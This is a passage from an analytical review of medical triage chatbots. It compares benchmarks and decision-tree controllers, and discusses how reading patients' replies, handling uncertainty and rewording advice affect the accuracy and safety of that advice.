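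Even so, when two annotators judged which path in each of 200 pairs was closer to the reference, the pathway cost matched their choices 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

The models' average deviation from the decision path rose from about 40% with the full case to 67% when they had to ask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again did best, at 55.92%. In one of its dialogues, it reached the right decision after leaving out some steps, adding others and reversing the order of two. Models that made more correct decisions didn't always follow the path more closely. With full cases, GPT-5.4 deviated least, at 28.41%, but made fewer correct decisions than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Extra reasoning didn't help models stay on the path, since the "thinking" versions of two Qwen models strayed further than the ordinary versions.

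### Whether the order matters

The order in which a model asks for findings can matter, even if it eventually gets every fact it needs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested this with ClinGuide-MT, a set of tasks based on diagnostic trees from guidelines and textbooks. In the tree for pelvic pain, for example, the examination that should come next depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. They took a path through a tree, withheld the last few findings on it and let the model request one finding at a time. The model could also request irrelevant findings.

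Models that requested findings in the tree's order were right more often, even among dialogues in which they obtained every necessary finding. The difference was larger when more findings were missing and there were more irrelevant ones to choose from. Obtaining all the necessary findings was the best predictor of a right answer, and requesting them in the tree's order was generally the second best.

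These are correlations, and a model that can interpret a tree will tend both to ask questions in the right order and to answer correctly. Putting the questions in order therefore might not raise accuracy by the same amount. But the correlations suggest that a model that asks questions out of order may also misapply the answers.

Huang and colleagues also ran an easier version in which the prompt contained all the source trees word for word. Accuracy rose substantially, but the models still made errors. This setup is close to the arrangement with the whole tree in the prompt, except that the model also had to find the right tree.

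In a related test with logic puzzles, the models usually detected that information was missing but underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. Models also often stopped asking before they had enough information. A triage chatbot that did this might stop after identifying the swollen ankles and never ask about sudden onset.

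### Tests without any questions to ask

Two other benchmarks measure whether models apply guidelines when they don't have to choose questions. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) built one of them, CPGBench, from 32,155 recommendations in 3,418 guidelines (*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*). They generated a conversation around each recommendation, cut it just before the clinician gave the recommendation, and had the model write the next reply without giving it the guideline. A judge model then checked whether the reply was consistent with the recommendation.

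GPT-5 did best, following the recommendation in 63.18% of conversations, and Llama 3 8B did worst, with 21.77%. GPT-5 scored 61.25% on 6,632 recommendations where a mistake or delay could cause severe harm within hours or days. The models were much better at identifying a recommendation that was already in the conversation, scoring from 71% to 90%. They have evidently learned a lot of guideline content that they don't apply without help.

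These scores are approximate. Tan and colleagues found that the judge sometimes accepted loose matches, such as a general mention of immunotherapy when the guideline recommended a particular drug. A reply can also be sound without containing the one recommendation the judge checks for. Still, CPGBench gives a rough idea of how well a chatbot performs when it has no tree and relies on what it learned in training.

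In *MedGUIDE*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can follow a tree to the right leaf when it has all the facts. They took 55 decision trees for 17 cancers from a network of American cancer centres and generated 7,747 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a patient, and the options are leaves from one tree. GPT-4.1 scored highest of 25 models, and every model with specialist medical training did poorly.

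Adding the tree to the prompt helped most of the models. Meditron-70B, a medical model, roughly doubled its score, from 0.230 to 0.462, on a scale where 1 is perfect and questions with more options count for more. Training models further on the 55 trees usually helped only a little. These results are a good reason for a chatbot to retrieve the tree when it's needed, but Meditron-70B still got more than half of the questions wrong with the right tree in its prompt.

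Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these tests. All 25 models tested in MedGUIDE are out of date, including GPT-4.1, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and so are the eight in CPGBench, the newest of which is GPT-5. ClinGuide-MT's GPT-5 and MEGA-CDP's GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also have successors. The newest scores on MedGUIDE and MEGA-CDP appear to be those in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, from October 2026, but they are for small models with about 8 billion parameters. That paper used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the code for its rules but didn't test them on the benchmarks. Both would probably do much better than the older models, but it is unknown whether they would still lose 30 or 40 points when they had to ask questions.

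### Taking the tree out of the prompt

Zou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a tree in the prompt and a tree in a tool. They used 484 test dialogues from FloDial, the troubleshooting dataset for cars and laptops, with a language model playing the user. They counted how often the chatbot reached the right end point, and how often it also passed through every node on the right path in order:

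| Model | Right end point, chart in prompt | Right end point, chart in tool | Full path, chart in prompt | Full path, chart in tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.16% | 91.92% | 79.29% | 90.88% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.43% | 91.30% | 80.12% | 90.46% |
| GPT-4o | 78.26% | 91.71% | 73.49% | 90.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.81% | 90.26% | 66.66% | 89.84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20% | 83.85% | 0.00% | 83.01% |

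With the chart in the prompt, GPT-5 reached the right end point in 87% of dialogues but followed the full path in only 79%, so in roughly 8% it reached the right end point after missing a step. With the tool, that share fell to about 1%. In troubleshooting, a missed step may not matter if the repair works. In triage, the missed step could be the question about chest pain, and a chatbot that gave one patient the right advice without asking it might give the next patient dangerous advice.

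The tool also made the choice of model less important. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did about as well as GPT-5 once the code held the flowchart. The tool helped GPT-5 least, so the benefit may shrink further as models improve. The models did far worse with a picture of the flowchart than with text, and GPT-5 followed the full path only 29% of the time.

Even with the tool, GPT-5 failed in 8.07% of dialogues because it chose the wrong answer from the allowed list, which accounts for almost all of its failures. The tool fixed errors in moving through the tree but not errors in reading, as its guarantee would suggest.

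*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* makes a similar comparison for written patient records. It describes MedDEx, in which a language model extracts the facts, code applies the guideline, and the model writes up the result. In one test on lung cancer cases, the code's choice of treatment scenario matched the clinicians' plan 79.9% of the time. A language model given the same facts and the guideline's own rules matched it 59.5% of the time. Telling the model to reason step by step barely changed this, at 58.3%, and also giving it nine worked examples reduced it to 35.4%.

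On MEGA-CDP, the small model Qwen3-8B reached the right conclusion in 83.17% of cases by itself and 96.29% when code applied the guideline. Chen and colleagues report 60.94% for the same model, so the two teams evidently scored answers differently. On MedGUIDE, using code changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, because several answer options could remain after the code had applied the tree.

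The code's accuracy depended on the quality of its input. In another lung cancer test, it matched the clinicians' scenario 67.0% of the time when it received facts in fixed fields and worked out the cancer stage itself. When the model supplied a free-text summary and its own guess at the stage, the figure fell to 24.7%. A controller for the breathlessness tree should likewise store "chest pain: unclear" in a fixed field rather than as a sentence it has to reinterpret later.

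### A controller for catheter care

The best test of a controller in a medical chatbot comes from the Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. In *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* (August 2026), Lee, Cho and colleagues describe a chatbot they built for cancer patients who go home with a thin tube (a catheter) in an arm vein. Patients have to keep the tube clean, flush it and notice signs of infection or a clot.

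The team compared three versions, all based on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, with extra training on catheter care. The first answered directly. The second also searched the hospital's teaching material. The third added 30 finite-state machines, controllers for small decision trees, with 72 yes/no branches in total. If a patient reports a fever, for example, the controller asks for the temperature and sends anyone above 38°C for immediate medical attention.

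Three nurses, each with at least ten years of experience, compared the replies to 43 questions based on real patients' enquiries. At least two of the three preferred the controller version for 34 questions (79%). The nurses gave the version with only the search added the lowest ratings, averaging 1.67 out of 5 for accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest this was because the teaching material was too brief and the search always added three passages, even when none was relevant.

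This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence about safety. The nurses weren't told which version had produced each reply, but they may have recognized the controller by its longer back-and-forth style. They judged which reply was best, so the study didn't measure how often the controller reached the right leaf. No patients took part, and both the questions and the protocols came from one hospital.

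The nurses also found the controller slow, rating its efficiency 3.33 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for the version that answered directly. One complained that a long exchange ended with only a contact number. Another said that a patient's "no" could lead straight to a message to call the hospital, and thought the patient might wonder "then why not just call right away?"

A more serious weakness of the design is that if the model can't tell whether a reply means yes or no, the program ends the tree and answers from the search instead. In the running example, the reply "no chest pain really" would end the tree at the question where control matters most, and the patient would get the kind of answer that the nurses rated lowest. TriageMD handles this better by staying at the question until it has a definite answer, although a patient who doesn't know the answer could get stuck.

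### The case against strict control

Experienced clinicians skip questions they can already answer, change the order when something worries them, and ask about things the tree's writers never considered. If a patient arrives gasping for breath, the doctor doesn't ask whether it came on suddenly. If the patient has a history of heart failure, the doctor may start by checking for swollen ankles. A strict controller does none of this, and it may perform worst with the unusual patients who most need judgement.

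Patients don't follow the tree either. The patient in the running example touched on questions 2 and 3 before the chatbot had asked anything. Others answer a question with one of their own, remember something later or correct an earlier answer. A chatbot that ignores all this annoys patients, who may then stop before reaching the advice.

The evidence in favour of control is also limited, because these tests mostly score agreement with a guideline, a tree or a clinician's plan, and none measures what happens to patients. A model loses points for departing from the tree even if its extra question was a good one, and more of these departures may be improvements as models get better.

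That last objection is hard to answer with the present data. But a clinic can check a tree in advance and correct it after a mistake, and it can't inspect how a model chooses its next question in the same way. For triage, this seems a good enough reason to let a program choose the next question for now. The other objections mostly concern rigid controllers, and a designer can make a controller more flexible without giving up its guarantee.

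**Skipping answered questions.** A controller can record facts in any order as the patient volunteers them, then go through the tree from the top and ask only for what is missing or unclear. In the running example, it would record the swollen ankles as a "yes", the chest pain as unclear and the sudden onset as unknown. It would ask about the onset, then the chest pain. If both answers were "no", it would reach question 3, find it already answered and recommend a doctor within a day. The patient would have answered two questions instead of three, and the controller would still have checked for an emergency before acting on the swollen ankles.

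FloCA does something similar, and its results show that it is better to risk repeating a question than to skip ahead. In 134 of the test dialogues, the user's first message had already answered the early questions. GPT-5 found the right starting point in 67.91% of these when it saw the whole chart, but in only 24.62% with the tool, because it tended to stay at an earlier node and ask again. However, it reached the right end point more often when it used the tool from the start (91.92% of all dialogues) than when Zou and colleagues let it choose the starting point from the whole chart and then use the tool (84.67%).

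Whether the controller skips a red-flag question that the patient has already answered should depend on the answer. If a patient volunteers that they have crushing chest pain, the controller can act on it at once. If they say they don't, it is safer to ask anyway, because missing a red flag is far more dangerous than sending one extra message.

Lee and colleagues also suggest extracting several facts from each reply, which would shorten the conversations that their nurses found too long. This works best when the questions are independent. In a tree like the one for pelvic pain, earlier answers determine which questions make sense next, so the controller still has to ask them in order.

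A patient may interrupt with a question such as "What counts as sudden?" FloCA looks up the answer in a list of common questions while the tool keeps its place in the chart, then returns to the same node. When the chart is in the prompt instead, the model has to work out its place from the conversation, and it more often chose the wrong next step after such an interruption.

FloCA can't go backwards, however. Zou and colleagues give the example of a user who first says that a fuse has blown and later realises that it hasn't. A patient might likewise say, "Actually, it did start suddenly, on Tuesday night." If the controller stores the answers separately from its position in the tree, it can correct the answer and go through the tree again, which would now lead to emergency care.

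A controller that looks only for an answer to the current question can miss an emergency. Suppose the chatbot asks about swollen ankles and the patient writes, "Yes, and my chest has gone tight." A strict controller would use only the "yes" and recommend seeing a doctor within a day. A red-flag interrupt is a separate check that looks for signs of an emergency in every message. When it finds one, it stops the tree and either gives emergency advice or asks one question to confirm.

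Such a check can miss emergencies. Noora Health's software caught 81% of those in its test messages. The check can also raise false alarms, which become more likely with each message because it runs on every one. If it wrongly fires on 1% of messages, a patient who sends eight has about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.08). Asking the patient to confirm reduces this risk, but the chatbot shouldn't ask if the message describes an obvious emergency. The published tests of tree-guided chatbots don't seem to measure how well interrupts work, so developers would have to test them separately.

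When a patient's replies suggest that the controller is using the wrong tree, it should search again and keep the facts it has recorded. For example, if it moves from the swollen-ankles tree to the breathlessness tree, it shouldn't ask about the ankles again. But it should carry over only what the patient said, because two trees can ask about the same symptom in different ways. A "no" to "Is your chest pain severe?" doesn't answer "Is there chest pain?"

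The controller should hand the conversation over to a clinician when the patient asks for a person, when no tree fits, when the answer to a red-flag question is still unclear after a second attempt, or when it reaches a leaf where the guideline leaves the decision to a clinician's judgement. In the running example, if the chatbot asks, "Do you have any pain, pressure or tightness in your chest now?" and the patient still writes "not really", a nurse should take over.

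The criticisms of the catheter chatbot show that merely telling patients to call the hospital wastes everything they have typed. The controller already has a list of the questions and answers, so it can send the nurse a summary with the patient's own words next to each recorded answer. It should also tell the patient why it is handing over and how soon to expect a reply. If no clinician is available in that time, the controller should treat the unclear answer as a "yes" and give the more urgent advice, which for chest pain means calling an ambulance.

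## Reading the patient's answers

The controller needs a yes or no about chest pain for question 2 of the breathlessness tree, but the patient has written "no chest pain really". The word "really" may be a hedge. The chatbot has only the text, without the tone of voice that a nurse on the telephone could use to judge whether to ask again.

### The decision at one node

MedDM's engine evaluates each node as "yes", "no" or "unable to determine". If the result is "unable to determine", it asks the patient, adds the reply to the dialogue and evaluates the node again. In Li and colleagues' sample conversation, this happens at the node "Feel any pain in chest".

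The prompt includes the whole dialogue, so the engine could judge question 2 from the opening message. But the engine has no verdict for "probably not", so the model has to treat "no chest pain really" either as "no", which moves the patient past a red-flag question, or as "unable to determine", which loses the hint that pain is unlikely.

TriageMD asks its question first, and its decision agent then labels the reply on four axes. If the patient answers question 2 with the same words, the labels should be:

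| Axis | What the label records | "No chest pain really" |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | Whether the reply is relevant to the question | Yes |
| Answered | Whether it gives a yes or a no | Yes |
| Actual answer | Which of the two it gives | No |
| Uncertain | Whether it expresses doubt | Yes, if the model notices the hedge |

With these labels, the system stays at question 2 and tries to confirm the answer. If the model misses the hedge, the system moves on to the swollen ankles and recommends seeing a doctor within a day. The prompt's examples of doubt are "maybe", "not sure" and "probably". They don't include "really", which is also ambiguous because "really no chest pain" would be a firm denial. A developer could add "not really" and similar phrases to the examples.

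The better design records the answer and the doubt separately, because a nurse who takes over learns more from "No, but uncertain" than from "unable to determine".

Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their system for nurses' notes, which allows only true or false values, can't distinguish a symptom the patient denied from one the note left out. They are developing an interactive version with an "unknown" state, in which the system would ask the caller a question or pass the case to a nurse.

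Making the model answer every question explicitly helps, even with only two labels. GPT-5.2 reached 90% accuracy when it just read the chosen guideline. Its accuracy rose to 95% when it filled in a form with a field for each question, and code then acted on the first "yes" and followed any link to another guideline.

### TriageMD's test on 37,200 replies

The 100 TriageMD charts contain 930 yes/no questions. For each one, Liu and colleagues had a language model write 40 replies of five kinds, making 37,200. Four models each wrote a full set, 148,800 replies in all, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. These are the average results, with examples of replies to the question "Are you more than three months pregnant?":

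| Kind of reply | Example | Certain and correct | Stayed at the question | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | "Nope." | 96.88% | 1.23% | 1.89% |
| Descriptive | "No, I just had a test recently, and it's negative." | 96.85% | 2.79% | 0.35% |
| Vague | "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible" | 23.49% | 76.19% | 0.31% |
| Uncertain | "I'm not sure. I haven't checked yet." | Not applicable | 99.53% | 0.47% |
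| Off-topic | A remark about tidying a closet | Not applicable | 98.26% | 1.74% |

Liu and colleagues report that 99.10% of the decisions were acceptable, meaning that the system either read the reply correctly or stayed where it was. Staying put is often right, but a program that labelled every reply off-topic and uncertain would score 100% and never get a patient past the first question. The 99.10% therefore measures how rarely the system misreads a reply and moves on, and gives little indication of how easily patients reach the advice.

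The system confidently misread almost no vague replies, but it understood the reply and moved on in only 23.49% of cases. In another 20.81%, it flagged the reply as unclear and failed to identify the intended yes or no. It stopped to confirm 76.19% of vague replies, so its provisional reading was wrong or missing in about 27% of those (20.81 / 76.19). The chatbot should therefore repeat the question in clearer words rather than ask "So you don't have chest pain?", which invites the patient to agree with a guess.

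Brief replies had the highest rate of confident errors. The rate depended heavily on which model wrote the replies. It was 5.06% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which often said yes indirectly, and 0.53% for Claude 3 Haiku. Some of these errors would do little harm. In three of the four published examples, including "Uh-huh" and "Absolutely", the system labelled a "yes" as unanswered or off-topic. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, it would then repeat the question, and the patient would have to answer again. The fourth example is worse, because the system recorded "Yeah, a bad cough for days now" as a "no" to a chest-pain question about recent surgery, an injury or severe coughing.

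Many of the off-topic errors were arguably not errors. One simulated patient, asked about new cosmetics on the lips, said no and then remarked on the strange weather. The system recorded a "no", but the answer key labeled the reply off-topic. Nearly all the off-topic errors were of this type.

The test also scored each reply separately. Becker's Hospital Review reported more than 30,000 simulated patient interactions, and Liu and colleagues' abstract refers to simulated conversations, but no simulated patient went through a chart from start to finish. The results can't show what happens when a patient gives a second vague reply or contradicts an earlier one, or how errors add up along a branch.

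### Why a model misreads a clear reply

Misreading the word "or" in questions was the most common cause of confident errors on descriptive replies, accounting for 58.6% of them. One chart includes the question, "Have you been vomiting or have you had diarrhea?" When a simulated patient confirmed diarrhea but denied vomiting, the system recorded a "no" because it treated the question as if both symptoms had to be present.

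Janiszewski and colleagues' system splits a question with several conditions into clauses, has the model judge each one, and uses code to combine the results by fixed rules. One question asks whether the patient is vomiting and whether the vomit contains red blood or black material, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. The program applies the exception after the other clauses. A chatbot could still ask about vomiting and diarrhea in one message if it recorded the two answers separately.

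Questions containing a negative also caused errors. A simulated patient who was asked "Do you get little or no exercise on most days?" replied, "No, I don't get much exercise." The reply means yes, but the system recorded a "no". People make the same mistake, so the best fix is to reword the question as "Do you exercise on most days?" Anyone who rewords it also has to swap the yes and no branches, or every patient will follow the wrong one.

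The system's most common error with vague replies was to interpret them too confidently. One reply to a question about whether bowel movements were painful began, "I wouldn't exactly call them pleasant," and the system recorded a definite "no". Patients who play down their symptoms are at particular risk from this error, because the chatbot treats their politeness or stoicism as a denial.

Running the model several times on the same text can expose some misreadings. Janiszewski and colleagues ran 50 of their cases ten times each and scored the results in five broad bands of urgency. Their system was right on every run for 47 cases and on only some runs for the other three, so disagreement between runs would have flagged every case it got wrong. But the same model without the guidelines was wrong on all ten runs in 12 cases, and repetition can't reveal an error that the model always makes.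 A chatbot could reasonably reread the replies to red-flag questions several times and treat any disagreement as uncertainty.

### Reading a whole case with CPGPrompt

*CPGPrompt* reports a test in which GPT-4o had to get through an entire tree, answering yes or no at each node. The researchers used a language model to write 323 patient vignettes in the style of clinical notes: 128 on headache, 99 on back pain and 96 on suspected prostate cancer. They repeated the test five times. Notes are in some ways easier to read than patients' replies, and for one set of headache notes the researchers even instructed the language model to state the diagnosis.

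The program missed no case that needed a referral, but a program that referred everybody would have done equally well on that measure. All 99 back-pain cases and 91 of the 96 prostate cases needed a referral. Only the headache set had many cases that didn't, 30 in all. In that set, 82% of the program's referrals were justified. Since the other 98 headache cases needed a referral, the program must have made about 120 referrals (98 / 0.82), of which 21 or 22 were unnecessary. It therefore referred about seven in ten of the headache patients who didn't need it.

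Choosing the right pathway was harder. These F1 scores give equal weight to each possible action:

| Type of case | Headache | Back pain | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion met | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| One met, another explicitly ruled out | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Several met | 0.41 | 0.73 | None tested |
| No criterion met | 0.06 | None tested | 1.00 |
| All cases | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

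For headache, the abstract reports 0.47 for the pathway and 0.85 for the decision to refer, but the detailed results report 0.44 and 0.90. The detailed results are more plausible, because a program that missed no referrals in this set would score at least 0.87 on that decision.

Headache was harder partly because its tree has 24 possible actions, compared with seven for back pain and 11 for prostate cancer. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. But the errors have causes that a designer can address with any model.

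Headache notes often contained negated findings, such as "denies neurological deficits", and the program tended to refer these patients anyway. The score of 0.06 comes from patients who met no criterion. The prostate tree mostly depends on blood-test results, which are either above a threshold or not, and the program was right on all five prostate cases that met no criterion. A chatbot should ask for a number when the patient can give one, such as asking what their temperature is rather than whether they feel feverish.

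TriageMD's mistake with the exercise question shows that negation errors can go in either direction. CPGPrompt tended to treat a denied symptom as a reason for referral, while TriageMD turned a "yes" that began with "no" into a denial. A developer therefore can't fix negation errors by making the model more or less cautious overall, and has to test for each kind separately.

**Time.** In the back-pain cases, the model sometimes failed to combine how long the pain had lasted with whether it was improving. A chatbot can ask about each separately, store the start date and calculate the duration in code. In the running example, "since last week" gives a rough start date but doesn't answer question 1, because breathlessness that began last week may have come on in a minute or over several days.

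**Stopping early.** The program usually took fewer steps than the guideline's path. The trees begin with the most urgent criteria, so one false "yes" near the top leads to a referral before the program reaches the right node. *CPGPrompt* presents this as a bias towards safety, which is fair for a tree ordered by urgency. In a diagnostic tree ordered differently, a false "yes" at the first node could make the program miss a dangerous condition.

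### Clear answers that are wrong

A model can read a reply correctly and still take the wrong branch because the patient's answer is false. According to *MTDiag* (2026), patients routinely make errors of comprehension, recall and expression when they give their history. TriageMD's labels can't reveal such an error if the patient sounds sure.

A confident misjudgement can be serious in an emergency call. In the first minutes after the heart stops, a person may gasp, and callers can mistake this for breathing. A call-handler in *All sorts of colours of emotions* described callers saying "oh yeah they're breathing" while the gasps were audible in the background. According to *A survey of factors associated with the successful recognition of agonal breathing*, emergency call takers in Ottawa recognised 56.3% of cardiac arrests over nine months, and such gasping is probably a key reason they missed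 the rest.

A text chatbot can't hear a patient gasping, but a caller's description can reveal it. One call-taker in *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* listened for descriptions such as snoring or sounding "like a fish". This suggests that a chatbot should ask what the patient or caller can observe before asking for a judgement. For example, "Can you finish a sentence without stopping for breath?" is easier to answer correctly than "Is your breathlessness severe?"

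Patients also hold things back. Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, cite research in which 60–81% of patients said they had withheld relevant information from clinicians. To compare the effects of different behaviours, they had a language model play patients in 85 cases. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioned these patients freely and made a diagnosis. With cooperative patients, the models were right 78.8% of the time on average. With difficult patients, accuracy changed as follows:

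| Patient's behaviour | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Incoherent | +2.4 |
| Vague | +0.7 |
| Occasionally contradictory | −3.1 |
| Partly mistaken about the illness | −5.9 |
| Impatient | −6.6 |
| Withholding facts | −9.9 |
| In complete denial | −10.3 |
| Inventing symptoms | −22.4 |

Vague and incoherent speech made no significant difference. Recent models can evidently cope with unclear wording when they are free to ask more questions, but weaker models may not. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, which also reads replies in TriageMD, became less accurate as simulated patients behaved more realistically, including when their language became more varied and noisy.

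False information did much more damage. Models that asked 17 or 18 questions recovered more of the withheld facts than those that asked about ten, but they were no better protected against invented symptoms.

The wrong answers that do the most harm may be different in triage. In one of Luo and colleagues' scripts, a patient with a harmless form of vertigo falsely reports slurred speech, which suggests briefly interrupted blood flow to the brain. That would ruin a diagnosis, but a triage tree would send the patient to emergency care, which is the safer mistake. Denying or concealing a real symptom is more dangerous, because the tree then leads to less urgent questions. A chatbot following the tree asks about the symptom only once, so it wouldn't return to the subject as a model that questions freely might.

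When patients may want to hide a symptom, the chatbot can explain why it is asking about it. For red flags, it can ask about the same danger in two ways. For example, it can ask about chest pain and then about pressure or tightness, because some people with a tight chest wouldn't call it pain.

Contradictions are easier to find because both statements are in the log. Suppose the patient says the breathlessness came on over several days, then later writes, "It hit me on Tuesday night." A program that compares each reply only with the current question will miss the conflict. MedDM's model could detect it, since the prompt contains the earlier dialogue, but none of the model's three verdicts means "this contradicts an earlier answer". The program could separately compare each new message with the recorded answers and ask about any conflict: "You said it came on slowly. Did something change on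 Tuesday night?" Until the patient replies, the program should act on the more urgent version.

### When the patient doesn't know

A patient who answers "I don't know" may not understand the question, may be unable to tell, may have no means of checking (no thermometer, for instance) or may prefer not to say. Repeating the same question doesn't help in any of these cases, but rewording it helps when the patient hasn't understood. When the patient can't tell, a simple instruction may help, such as pressing a thumb against the ankle to see whether it leaves a dent.

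MedDM treats them all alike and leaves the model to reason from the rest of the branch. The patient still gets an answer, but the program no longer controls the decision when the facts are least certain. In the running example, the branch calls for emergency care for chest pain and a doctor within a day for swollen ankles. Because swollen ankles are the only definite match, the model might well choose the less urgent advice and overlook the possibility of chest pain.

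Liu and colleagues propose a third branch for uncertain answers, which would keep the decision in the tree. For each question, a clinician would decide in advance which step should follow an uncertain answer. This would be more work for the tree's writers, since TriageMD alone has 930 questions, but they could start with the questions about red flags.

A controller can also work out how much the missing answer matters by following both branches with the facts it already has. The patient in the running example has swollen ankles, so answering "no" about chest pain leads to advice to see a doctor within a day, while "yes" leads to advice to call an ambulance. That difference is large enough to justify another question. If both branches led to the same advice, the chatbot could accept "I don't know" and continue.

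### Asking again or assuming the worst

Each request for confirmation makes the system less likely to take the wrong branch but gives the patient another chance to stop replying. In TriageMD's test, the system moved on after about 24% of vague replies. If a patient keeps answering vaguely and each reply has the same 24% chance of moving the system on, about 44% of such patients will still be at the same question after three replies (0.76³ ≈ 0.44). None of these studies measured how many real patients would stop replying. In Luo and colleagues' test, impatience lowered accuracy even though the simulated patients stayed until the end.

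If the answer to a red-flag question is still unclear after a second attempt and no clinician can take over, the program needs a default. The two simplest defaults are "no" and "yes", and both have performed poorly. Janiszewski and colleagues' system treats missing information as a "no", and it did badly on vignettes that lacked detail. CPGPrompt leaned towards "yes" and referred most of the headache patients who didn't need a referral.

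The choice depends on how likely the danger is and how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the red flag after an unclear answer, *H* the harm of missing it and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Assuming "yes" is better when the expected harm of moving on is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

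If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as sending an unnecessary ambulance, the program should assume "yes" whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. The 50 is only an illustration, and a clinic would have to choose its own figure.

An unclear answer can raise *p*. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* examined how callers described the breathing of unconscious patients in calls that dispatchers had handled as cardiac arrests. Callers' uncertainty about the breathing was strongly associated with a real arrest. Call-takers in *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* treat a doubtful description as ineffective breathing and start resuscitation. This evidence comes from unconscious patients, for whom *p* is already high, so it doesn't justify sending an ambulance whenever a patient with a sore throat answers hesitantly.

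False alarms also affect more than the single patient. *CPGPrompt* lists burdened emergency services, longer waits and unnecessary tests. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 40% of emergency department visits in the United States are not urgent, and built TriageMD partly to reduce such visits. A chatbot that treated every doubt as an emergency would add to these visits.

The default should therefore differ from node to node. In the running example, unresolved doubt about chest pain justifies emergency advice. At question 4, a patient who has no cough and no thermometer may be unsure about fever, but the answer only affects whether they should see a doctor soon or book a routine appointment, so the chatbot can recommend the earlier visit without asking again.

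## Wording the advice without adding or losing anything

Suppose the patient in the running example confirms that the breathlessness came on slowly and that there is no chest pain, pressure or tightness. The controller then reaches the leaf "see a doctor within a day". Real leaves often contain a little more, so suppose the full text is:

> See a doctor within a day. Call an ambulance if you get chest pain or become breathless at rest.

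A chatbot could send this unchanged. TriageMD instead has a language model word the advice, and a model that is trying to be friendly might write:

> Sorry to hear you're so puffed! It's probably a bit of fluid building up, so try to see a doctor in the next day or so. If you get chest pain, call an ambulance.

This is easy to read, but it differs from the leaf in three ways. The model added a cause, fluid, which the tree never assessed. It softened the deadline with "try to" and "or so", which make waiting another day sound acceptable. It also dropped one of the conditions for calling an ambulance, so a patient who wakes up at night gasping but has no chest pain isn't told to call one.

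A fourth problem arises if the patient writes back, "Can I take one of my dad's water tablets until then?" These tablets make the body pass more fluid, so the invented cause makes "yes" sound sensible. A language model can easily answer the question even though the tree doesn't cover it.

### How often models change what they reword

The closest evidence comes from doctors' short replies to patients. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, told four models to make 163 replies to patients who'd had prostate surgery more empathetic without changing the meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 91.5% of the medical facts, and three smaller models kept 78–80%. About 9.5% of the facts in Gemini's versions had no basis in the doctor's reply, compared with 21–25% for the smaller models.

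The models expanded the shortest replies the most. Their versions of replies under 200 characters contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts as the originals. Gemini's additions were mostly grounded in the original, but only 65% of the facts in Mistral 7B's versions of short replies were. The leaf above has fewer than 100 characters, so it is the kind of text that a model is most likely to expand.

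Gemini added more unsupported facts when the prompt asked for "extreme" empathy. The share of its facts that were based on the original fell from 91% to 78%, while the share of original facts it kept hardly changed.

Two urologists reviewed Llama 3.1's 163 versions and flagged possible errors or fabrications in 32. Thirteen contained follow-up recommendations that the doctor hadn't made, and 11 unfounded assumptions or inaccuracies. The rest gave unnecessary advice or had the wrong tone, for example by offering false reassurance. A stricter prompt helped, although the test of it covered only 14 messages. With that prompt, Gemini kept 99% of the facts, and 93% of the facts in its versions had a basis in the original.

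In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) had GPT-4 simplify 20 British guides to giving injectable medicines. Three pharmacists compared 153 subsections with the originals. At least one of them found an omission in 20% of the subsections, a change of meaning in 12% and an addition in 5%. One change turned "hypotension" (low blood pressure) into "hypertension" (high blood pressure). Others weakened a safety warning or made a possible side effect sound probable. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

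Deadlines are easy to distort because the same words can express different kinds of time limit. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B reword the fixed messages of a diet chatbot. One message told users that the chatbot needed at least three days of food records, but the model turned it into a request to wait at least three days. Telling the model the purpose of each message reduced such errors. Developers of a medical chatbot could similarly label "within a day" as the latest time for seeing a doctor.

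### Hallucination with and without a source

A leaf gives the model a source to work from, and several studies have compared models with and without one. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GPT-4o with patients about to have a hip replacement at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Doctors typed in the patients' questions and read out the answers. GPT-4o answered the first 12 patients' questions on its own and the next 12 patients' questions with a hospital document about the operation. Doctors found hallucinations, defined to include false or misleading statements, in 15 of 39 answers without the document (38%) and 5 of 52 with it (10%).

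In four of those five cases, the document did not contain the answer. The prompt had told the model to use only the document, but it answered anyway. The same problem occurred with the question about water tablets.

The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups asked different questions, and Donner and colleagues assigned patients in order of arrival instead of at random. The answers with the document were about a third as long, so there was less text that could contain mistakes.

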